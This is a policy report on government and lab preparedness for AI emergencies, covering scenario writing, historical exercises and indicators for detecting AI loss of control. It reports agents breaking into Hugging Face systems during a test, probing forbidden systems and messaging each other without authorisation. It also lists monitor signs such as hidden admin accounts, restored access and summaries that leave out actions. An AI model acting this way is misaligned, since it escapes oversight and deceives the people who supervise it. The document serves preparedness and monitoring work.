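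To judge deployability, the rater asks whether the government could deploy the measure by Thursday night, the last moment before it stops working well. The government would have two days to find a legal power, draft an order and reach the right engineers. The rater answers no, so the government would have to prepare this capability in advance.

A decision rule then turns thousands of such ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, has an effectiveness of at least 2 and has side effects of no more than 2. Dividing by the number of scenarios gives a score:

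No-regret score = (number of scenarios where A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2) ÷ (number of scenarios)

A capability that passes in 14 of 28 scenarios scores 0.5, regardless of how likely the scenarios are. The other rules use the same ratings, and one also uses the severity of the scenario (S), where 1 is a national crisis, 2 a global catastrophe and 3 a threat to humanity's existence.

| Rule | Condition | Does the invented rating pass? |
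|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | No |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Yes |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Only if the scenario is existential |

The name "no-regret" overstates what the first rule guarantees. The rule allows side effects rated in the middle of the scale, which the clinic's patients might well regret. It also leaves out the answers on deployability and necessity, so a capability can score highly even if the government could improvise it or do without it. A planner should read those answers alongside the score before spending any money.

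### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Its own members rated each of the 13 at most twice, and they say they treat the resulting ranking as tentative.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the top two capabilities under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds, a government could start preparing before it has settled on a strategy. However, the rules agree partly because four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2. The decisive-only rule requires a 3, and it gave a different order. Mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, so it seems to help somewhat in most crises but to be decisive in very few. Containing AI systems already in use rose to 0.32, or about nine scenarios in 28.

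The ratings also suggest that governments could improvise very little. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could do without preparation was 62% for loss of control, 57% for power concentration, 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. In biology and cyber, existing institutions could take on some of the work. Some loss of control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had prepared 11 of them might still fail. A scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work) needed none of the 13, so either the list has a gap or an emergency response cannot solve this problem.

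Mengesha and colleagues describe expert time as the bottleneck. A full table would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs. If three people each spent 20 minutes rating every pair, the work would take 1,820 hours, about one person's working year. A government could easily pay for that, but it would be harder to find raters who know both AI and emergency powers. The team also tried using language models as raters, but says someone must first check them against experts.

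The method identifies what a government should have ready but not when to use it. It also assumes a generically competent government, so each country would have to audit its actual capabilities. The UK already has a suitable process in its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues want AI scenarios added to it.

### Playing the scenario out

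Ratings rely on guesses about how officials would behave, and a role-played exercise can test some of those guesses. Players act as ministers, officials or company executives, receive the news in stages and decide what to do. In the "Day After" series from RAND, an American research organisation, players deal with a future crisis and then return to the present to discuss what they should do now. Their answers list the capabilities they have just found they lacked. Richard Clarke's Learjet exercise in 1998 revealed one such gap, in rules of engagement.

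RAND has also run war games on loss of control. It concluded that governments and others "lack a common framework to analyse and respond" to such risks (quoted in Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, 2026).

Players can also take the attacker's side. In a RAND study published in 2024, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. A year later, several developers could not rule out that their new models could help attackers with such planning. Findings about a model's abilities become outdated when newer models replace it, unlike findings about missing legal authority, which hold until someone fixes the gap.

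Exercises also introduce people to each other. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a crisis without moving any real equipment. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes one at the Pentagon on 27 April with 14 senior figures from the cybersecurity industry. Mengesha and colleagues recommend checking such contacts in advance, because in the 2007–08 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic people had to build their response networks during the emergency.

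### Separating the writers from the people who price

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose an exercise for AI similar to one that US insurers already carry out for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government shares extreme losses. Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a scenario, and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. For another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimate came to more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million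 a year.

*Dark Speculation*, which gives the theory behind scenario units, recommends that one group write the scenarios, that an independent group estimate their likelihood and cost, and that each then revise its work in light of the other's. Separating the groups helps because writers who estimated the likelihood and cost of their own scenarios would be tempted to make them look important, and insurers who wrote the scenarios would tend to choose events they already knew how to price.

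The underlying model is simple. Total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each catastrophe in it:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one. Suppose the AI accidents seen so far happen once every ten years and cost $5 billion each, which averages $0.5 billion a year. The writers then think of an accident that nobody has seen, and the underwriters judge that it would happen once in 200 years and cost $1 trillion, which adds $5 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who used only past accidents would miss about 90% of the total.

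However, nobody can supply a "once in 200 years" figure for AI. The Treasury's exercise avoids this problem by having insurers estimate what an event would cost if it happened. This makes the August proposal more practical than the December paper, but it weakens Carpenter and colleagues' claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. Insurers who only estimate a scenario's cost don't have to say whether they find it plausible. They would also count only the losses they insure, which would leave out humanity's permanent loss of control because no insurer covers it.

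Others doubt that insurers are able to do this job at all. LawAI argues that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to cyber risk and would find many of the most significant AI risks even harder to model. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that even then underwriters could price risk but not control it. These are strong objections to relying on insurance to make AI companies safer, but they matter less if a scenario unit only wants to borrow actuaries to estimate damage.

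### When to revise

Mengesha and colleagues would reopen the library whenever a signpost occurs, meaning an event chosen in advance that shows conditions have changed. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 would have been one. OpenAI took more than two days to realise that its own agents were responsible, whereas the lab in the invented rating above noticed its escaped model within two days. If the rater moves that lab's call from Wednesday to Saturday, there are copies of the model in three countries by the time of the call, and a shutdown order to one company achieves almost nothing. Effectiveness falls to 1, and the capability no longer passes the no-regret rule for this scenario. The unit should then advise the government to spend more on detecting an escape sooner.

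A scenario unit also has to revise its work quickly, because if it takes more than a year to publish, it will often be describing AI that people have stopped using. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) grew out of work in 2023, but the office did not publish it until April 2025. Its replacement came out in June 2026. METR estimates that in the two years to February 2026, the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes to 12 hours.

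### Existing units and the Pentagon's committee

The UK's Government Office for Science has a standing foresight team that covers the future in general. According to the office's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, the team offers other departments advice, training, toolkits and a network of people doing similar work. The US Federal Insurance Office is in some ways closer to a scenario unit, because it writes a detailed catastrophe scenario each year and can compel others to respond to it, though its subject is terrorism.

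U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law passed in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee specifically for advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the department's head of AI. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, analyse how such systems might develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and work out how commanders could keep oversight of AI and override it. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version. It dissolves on 31 December 2027.

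Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence by 30 June that the committee had met or even existed, and none seems to have appeared since. The department does not have to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to people with less power.

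In March, Senator Jim Banks' office published a letter asking for a briefing within 60 days (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The senator also suggested questions for the committee, such as how the United States would detect secret Chinese data centres and whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one country gained a lasting lead. The questions are mostly about China, and none covers how an American lab, or the Pentagon itself, might lose control of its own systems.

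Changes at the Pentagon have made the committee harder to follow. The AI office whose head sits on the committee became the Super Intelligence Office after a September executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its website now names only two officials, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). A separate Pentagon office, which oversees the military's responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

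The steering committee is temporary and its members all have other jobs, so it is not a scenario unit. But it has the seniority that most scenario writers lack, and could use it to recommend a small permanent unit in its January report and find the money for it.

### A small unit in a government and in a lab

A government could start a scenario unit with about eight people. Seven would be specialists: two people who have worked on frontier models, a biologist, a cybersecurity specialist, an emergency planner, a lawyer who knows what powers the government already has, and someone who can design exercises. The eighth would run the unit and would need enough standing to get calls returned. The unit would cost about $7 million a year, assuming the same cost per head as the Technology Policy Institute's proposed centre. Outside experts should do part of the rating so that the writers are not the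 only people judging their own work.

In its first year the unit could write about 30 scenarios, rate the capabilities that seem most important and run two exercises. Its main product for ministers should be a short list of perhaps ten missing capabilities, each with a cost, a date and a named department that ought to be responsible for it. The monitoring body would get a separate list of indicators. Mengesha and colleagues note that a scenario library describes threats without revealing intelligence, so allies could share their libraries.

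A lab's unit can be smaller because its scenarios concern its own models. Three people might be enough: a researcher who can see test results for unreleased models, a security engineer, and someone from operations who knows how to shut systems down. Before the lab gives a model new access, such as an internet connection or permission to run experiments overnight, the unit would write two pages on how that access could lead to a disaster and what would limit the damage. Every few months it would run an unannounced, timed drill in which the person on night duty has to disconnect a test model from the network. If disconnecting the model takes four hours and the scenario allows only one, the lab should delay the new access until its staff can do it in time.

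## What scenario units have and have not achieved

No government has run a scenario unit for AI long enough to show results. The closest evidence comes from two sets of emergency exercises, a collection of American planning scenarios, and an Israeli intelligence office whose staff argue against the prevailing view. In each case people imagined disasters in advance, and the records show at least part of what officials did next, though none of these was a full scenario unit.

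### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for New Orleans, then veered away. Much of the city lies below sea level behind levees, and the near miss prompted Louisiana's emergency planners to work out what a direct hit would do. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no response. Work began in late 2001 but kept stalling, partly because FEMA moved staff to homeland security. Money came through in March 2004, and the planners had to spend it by the end of September.

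The planners invented Hurricane Pam, which testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee describes as a strong, slow-moving Category 3 hurricane that left 10 to 20 feet of water in the city. The scenario predicted 67,000 deaths, with 200,000 to 300,000 people still needing evacuation after the storm. More than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies worked through the scenario in July 2004, and by 6 August they had a 120-page draft plan.

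The plan had large gaps. FEMA had found the original proposal too expensive, so the state cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which witnesses said other studies already covered. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. At the transport workshop in late July 2005, participants judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% done. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a storm arrived. The city's emergency chief told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. This problem was still unsolved when Katrina struck on 29 August.

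The exercise still helped. FEMA's staff passed the draft around as the storm approached, and medical teams used the triage sites it described. Rescuers took thousands of people by boat and helicopter to dry ground, as the plan proposed, but many then waited for days without food or water because no transport came. The Senate's investigators concluded that Pam had improved the response and would have improved it far more if the work had finished earlier. Some of their evidence came from people with a stake in the exercise, such as the head of the company that ran it. But the failure to provide buses supports their view that finishing earlier would have helped, because the planners had identified that problem a month before.

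### Exercise Cygnus and a single kind of pandemic

British planners also left work unfinished, and their scenario was too narrow. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the government had prepared for a pandemic of only one disease, influenza. Its 2019 risk assessment assumed that an influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people in the UK, while any other new infectious disease would kill about 200. The second figure came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that hardly reached Britain. Covid-19, caused by a related virus, had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023.

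An official review warned in 2010 that people might read a "reasonable worst case" as a prediction. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. A few variations on one scenario cost little compared with a pandemic, though her budget may not have covered them.

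Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 participants in Exercise Cygnus dealt with an imaginary influenza pandemic that had already reached its seventh week and could infect half the population. The main finding was that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Because the exercise started in week seven, nobody practised stopping the disease from spreading.

A smaller exercise that February, Alice, had come closer to the right question. Its scenario began with three patients who had MERS, another coronavirus, and grew to 50 cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak. They asked for a briefing paper on South Korea and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the exercise's 12 actions to anyone, and neither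 document was ready when Covid-19 arrived.

Cygnus led the government to set up a board in March 2017, with a deadline of early 2018 to fix the problems the exercise had found. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. Hallett points out that the board was going to miss its deadline anyway. It had produced a draft emergency bill and some plans for handling large numbers of deaths, but in June 2020, with the pandemic under way, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

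Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, testified that hearing about the board had reassured him everything was in hand. Any exercise risks reassuring ministers in this way, because a minister who learns that officials have found 22 problems and formed a committee may worry less than one who has heard nothing.

Hallett believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on past exercises. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, went further and suggested that learning from other countries might have spared Britain its first lockdown, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Hallett's claim is better supported for Alice than for Cygnus. South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after MERS, and it quickly found and isolated Covid-19 cases in January 2020. Most of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were about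 coping with large numbers of sick and dead people, so acting on all of them would still have left Britain without a system for mass testing.

### Fifteen scenarios, twelve about terrorism

The White House drew up the 15 National Planning Scenarios after 9/11 to guide American emergency planning. Twelve were about terrorism, and the other three covered an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. FEMA used them to derive a national list of the capabilities that governments should have. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list towards terrorism.

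It is hard to say how much damage the skew toward terrorism did. Some preparations for an attack, such as hospitals that can treat thousands of casualties, are just as useful after an earthquake, but others, such as radiation detectors, are not. The set also included a hurricane, so a better balance of scenarios would not have been enough to secure drivers for New Orleans. In 2011 President Obama ordered a new national preparedness goal covering natural disasters as well as terrorism, and FEMA replaced the old list.

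An AI scenario unit could easily repeat the mistake. If a government founded one in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, its staff would probably write mostly about escaped models and neglect other threats, such as a company using an obedient model to seize power.

### Israel's office for disagreement

Israel's experience is a test of whether a permanent office can do better than a one-off exercise. Israeli military intelligence set up such an office in 1974, after the Yom Kippur War, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. The office, formally the Department of Control, checks other analysts' assessments and argues against them. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is roughly Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true".

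In September 2023 most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a war. According to a television report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the office challenged this view in notes on 21 and 26 September and argued against it at two meetings. The officer expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. Both notes reportedly went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people.

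The account comes from a letter the officer wrote that December, when anyone in military intelligence would have wanted to show they had seen the attack coming. The letter, as reported, mentions no reply from any recipient. The army did not change its basic assessment, and the attack caught it unprepared.

The reported warning gave a motive and a rough date but no method, although others in military intelligence knew of a likely one. The directorate had held a Hamas plan for a mass invasion for more than a year, and in July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas had just rehearsed something very similar. Her superiors thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm several times and been ignored. A former head of the review office holds that a strategic warning must draw on all available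 sources, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*. One document that combined the motive, the plan and the rehearsal would have been much harder to dismiss than separate warnings.

The army was slow to examine this. Its first inquiries did not cover how officers had handled the attack plans they had been receiving since 2018, and the chief of staff appointed a panel to investigate that only in November 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*. An expert committee has also recommended that the army prioritize preparing for surprise wars, according to Israel National News.

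The office had almost every feature that someone designing such a unit would want, including permanence, a clear task and direct access to the people in charge, but it did not change their minds.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Betts would explain this by saying that leaders discount anyone whose job is to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, tested this by having small groups discuss a problem with one member who opposed the majority. That member either sincerely disagreed or had been assigned to play devil's advocate. Groups with an assigned advocate knew that the advocate really held the view, knew that the advocate did not, or did not know either way. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of assigned advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth's team found that an assigned advocate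 led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

These were short laboratory discussions, and intelligence officers who have worked together for years might react differently. Assigned dissent also seems better than none. In 1990 Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that decisions were generally better with a devil's advocate than with a single expert's unchallenged advice.

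The Israeli officer appears to have been sincere, but readers of the notes could not easily tell, because the office would have argued against the prevailing view anyway. A scenario unit has a similar problem, since it writes about disasters whether or not its staff expect them. It could say which few scenarios its staff actually worry about. It could also recruit people who already hold an unpopular view, such as an engineer who has left a lab over its containment plans.

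### More reasons, and inflated probabilities

Supporters of imagining a failure and working backwards usually cite *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989). The three psychologists asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Certainty mattered more than timing. People who took the outcome as definite gave fuller explanations with more concrete incidents.

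In 2007 the psychologist Gary Klein wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that the method makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 study does not support this, because it measured the explanations people produced and never checked them against what later happened. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of ten may still miss the right one. The longer list can help a scenario unit find ways a plan could fail, but the unit should not claim that the method improves forecasts.

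Klein later tested the method with Veinott and Wiggins (2010). They asked 178 people to assess a plan for an influenza epidemic using one of five approaches. People's confidence in the plan fell more when they imagined that it had failed than when they used another approach, such as listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence would have been good for British planners in 2016. But the experiment could not show that the lower confidence was more accurate, and the method could also make a team lose faith in a good plan.

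Detailed scenarios also have a drawback, because they make events seem more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it can't happen without it. Yet the average estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The invasion made the break seem more plausible by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

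Writing many scenarios can also inflate the total probability people assign to them. When Tetlock had experts work through several possible futures in detail, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In an experiment by Sherman and colleagues (1985), people imagined catching an invented disease. Those given symptoms that were easy to picture then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to. A minister who struggles to picture an AI catastrophe might therefore be less worried after a briefing than before it.

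A partial remedy is to ask readers to estimate the probability of the broad event, such as a model escaping from any lab this year, before they read the scenario. If their estimate triples afterwards and the scenario contains no new evidence, the writing probably caused the increase.

### Three hard cases

If a unit has covered the plausible dangers by its third year, its staff might keep busy by writing stranger scenarios, such as an AI that bribes a submarine crew or one that forges messages from space. It would be better to judge new scenarios by whether they change any preparation than to ban strange ones, since a ban before 9/11 would have ruled out an airliner hitting the Pentagon. If the submarine scenario requires only what 12 earlier scenarios already require, the unit should record it in a paragraph. If ten new scenarios in a row add nothing, the staff should stop writing and spend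 their time on exercises. Outsiders should judge whether new scenarios add anything, since the staff's jobs may depend on the answer.

Deciding what to publish is harder. A detailed account of how to make a pathogen with AI might help someone do it, but secrecy also keeps findings from people who could use them to prepare. The body representing English and Welsh councils did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the Covid-19 inquiry that knowing about quarantine earlier would have changed local plans. Nurses' representatives and private care homes could not learn from Cygnus either.

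A unit can usually separate an attack's consequences from its method. Hospitals need to know how many patients would arrive, with what symptoms and how quickly, but not how the attacker made the pathogen. The unit can publish the consequences and show the method to a few people who could block a step in it. For loss-of-control scenarios, it should also keep its list of indicators private, because developers train models on public text and a model could learn from the list which traces the monitors look for. Some scenarios will have no part that is both safe and useful to publish, and for those the unit will have to accept less outside criticism.

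In the third case, the scenario gets the kind of disaster right but a detail wrong. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a surge that went over the top of the levees, whereas in Katrina the levees and floodwalls broke. (Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported Senator Susan Collins as saying that the states had originally planned for a breach and a full evacuation but simulated a milder storm after budget cuts.) The difference mattered little to rescuers, because either way the city would be under water and people would need boats, doctors and buses. But it would have mattered a great deal to an engineer choosing which floodwall to strengthen.

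Britain's error did more harm. Planners had assumed that they could not stop an influenza pandemic, so they prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead. When a virus came that they might have contained, they had not prepared to contain it.

A unit can look for such errors by changing one detail of a scenario at a time and checking which preparations still work. For example, a scenario might involve a model that copies itself to rented machines. If the model hides in the lab's own computers instead, an agreement with hosting companies is useless, but the lab's drill for disconnecting a model still helps. The unit should tell the government that the agreement depends on one assumption about where the model goes. The unit can't test every detail this way, but an hour spent replacing influenza with SARS in the Cygnus scenario would have raised the question of mass testing.

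### Judging a unit fairly

Whether a scenario unit predicted the next disaster is a poor test of its value. Pam's plans helped when Katrina came, even though the exercise had overestimated deaths by a factor of more than 30. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, partly because it moved faster than the simulated storm and most residents left beforehand. The Israeli officer correctly predicted a confrontation within three weeks of the attack, but his prediction made no visible difference. A unit that expected to be scored on predictions would also learn to write vague scenarios, such as "a serious AI incident at a major company", which would soon come true and help nobody prepare.

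A fairer measure is the number of gaps a unit finds that departments had missed. Each department could list its weaknesses before it sees a scenario and again afterwards. If the two lists match, the unit has found no gaps that the department had missed.

How early a question came up is also worth recording. The participants in Exercise Alice asked about mass quarantine almost four years before Covid-19, which was enough time for a slow government to build a system. The Pam workshop's question about the missing bus drivers was also good, but it came only a month before Hurricane Katrina, too late for a slow government to act on it.

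Scenario units can also be judged by how many plans change. Cygnus did badly on this measure, with eight of 22 lessons completed after 44 months. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six, an action plan that says who will do what. Anyone could then see whether the unit had failed to find problems or the departments had failed to fix them. A unit should not take all the blame when departments fail to fix problems, but if no plan has changed after several years, the government should move the unit, give it more authority or close it.

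Real events are still an important check on the whole scenario library. After each serious incident, the unit should ask whether any of its scenarios, even one with the wrong cause, would have led people to prepare what they turned out to need. An occasional miss is acceptable, but if the answer is no three times in a row, the unit is imagining the wrong kinds of disaster and needs new people to write its scenarios.

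## How a monitoring body looks for early evidence

A monitoring body takes the scenarios from a scenario unit and looks for signs that one of them is coming true. Intelligence analysts have a method for this, called indicators and warning. As Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly explain in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), American analysts began using it early in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop deployments. The classic account is *Anticipating surprise* (2002) by Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense.

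### From a scenario to six indicators

Analysts list what would have to happen before the disaster in a scenario. For each step, they choose an observable sign of it, decide who can supply the information, and check at fixed intervals. For example, an army preparing to invade has to stockpile fuel near the border, so an analyst might ask for satellite photographs of certain depots every Monday.

Suppose a frontier lab lets thousands of AI agents run experiments day and night. In the scenario, agents working on separate tasks start to share what they find. They obtain access to the lab's systems that nobody gave them, and eventually they can restore that access whenever staff remove it. To get that far, the agents need a way to communicate, extra permissions, computing power and staff who do not notice. Monitors could look for six indicators:

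| Indicator | Source and interval | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on separate tasks leave messages for each other | Server records, daily | The lab allows some agents to work together |
| An administrator account exists that no employee created | Access records, daily | A set-up program created it automatically |
| Some computing use belongs to no project | Bills, weekly | Somebody forgot to stop an experiment |
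| An agent's summary of its work leaves out things it did | A sample of summaries and logs, weekly | The summary is short or careless |
| Staff approve agents' changes faster than anyone could read them | Approval records, monthly | The changes are trivial |
| Access comes back after staff remove it | Security team, immediately | A backup restored the old settings |

An indicator is useful to the extent that the scenario makes it more likely. Suppose unexplained computing use would turn up in nine out of ten weeks of the scenario, but also in three out of ten ordinary weeks. It is only three times as likely under the scenario, so a monitor who finds some learns little. Access that returns after being removed might turn up in only half the weeks of the scenario, but in one ordinary week out of 1,000, which makes it 500 times as likely under the scenario.

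Returning access is therefore the best of the six signs for telling the scenario apart from a harmless explanation, and the security team can check within an hour whether a backup ran. The unknown administrator account is nearly as good, since somebody at the lab should be able to say which program created it. Messages between agents are harder to interpret unless monitors know which agents are allowed to work together.

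Quick approvals of agents' work could be the earliest sign of trouble, although they don't show what the agents are doing. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) found in *Signals in the Noise* that people review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

Early indicators tend to be more ambiguous than late ones. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a consultancy, grades indicators by how far ahead of the event they appear, and gives the lowest grade to those that appear less than a week before. The return of agents' access would probably get that grade, because agents that can restore their own access have almost reached the bad outcome. Monitors can use the early indicators to decide where to look more closely and the late ones to decide whether to raise an alarm.

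No list of events for a monitoring body to watch for will be complete. Nuclear engineers use a similar method. In 1975 the American *Reactor Safety Study* broke a reactor accident down into smaller observable events and estimated the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works when engineers can specify in advance how a machine might fail, which they cannot do for frontier AI. A monitoring body therefore also needs sources that pick up events missing from its list.

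### A published list and its warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology published a more general list of seven indicators in February 2026: scheming (secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The list covers many scenarios, but the team had already found evidence of all seven in experiments or in everyday use. Monitors can't learn much from seeing one again, so they would have to track how often each occurs and how serious it is.

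A scale proposed in February sets warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the evidence comes only from research. At Level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and at Level 5 the means of control have broken down. In August the Institute for Security and Technology rated that summer's incidents at Level 2. But in one of them it also found three indicators together, which the scale lists under Level 4. The scale does not make clear whether a case has to meet every condition for a level or just one, so two careful monitors could rate the same event two levels apart. A monitoring body would have to settle this before it attached any action to a level.

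### What model tests can miss

Tests are the best source on what a model can do, but their results depend heavily on the conditions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how readily its models would attack computer systems during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A monitor who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge how the models behave in the other setting.

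Scores also don't always show how a model got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores on ExploitGym. A monitoring body that received only the scores would have seen nothing unusual.

Full records of tests and training are much more informative. When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the main model involved, it found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during the run. Anyone plotting those rates at the time might have had several weeks' warning. But OpenAI found these trends after improving its monitoring tools with the incident in mind, and its earlier tools might have missed them.

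### Incident reports and near misses

Lawmakers have concentrated on making companies report incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares most of the current reporting deadlines. California's ordinary 15-day deadline and the start date of New York's law come from the statutes.

| Law or code | What developers report | Deadline |
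|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU, Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
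| EU, Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The EU code has longer deadlines for some other harms. Signing it is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models who don't sign must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Most of these deadlines are short enough to be useful, but a company can only report an incident it has recognised. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after making the connection. Anthropic told its testing partner and began contacting the affected organisations three days after it found its own incidents. In both cases, far more time had passed before anyone at the company understood what had happened.

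Near misses are easier to overlook, because nobody has been hurt and there may be no duty to report them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but the bill would not cover it because it happened during a structured test. The draft predates Hugging Face's announcement by three days, so the sponsors may not have had such a case in mind when they wrote it.

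Staff can also discard a warning before it leaves the company. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its automated monitors had flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false positives. A monitoring body that asks only for confirmed incidents will not hear of such cases. It could also ask for a sample of dismissed warnings and check whether reviewers had good reasons to dismiss them. Labs may be more willing to share these if a report cannot count against them. The EU code already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

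### China's early-warning policy

In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, at a Politburo study session, Xi Jinping called for systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

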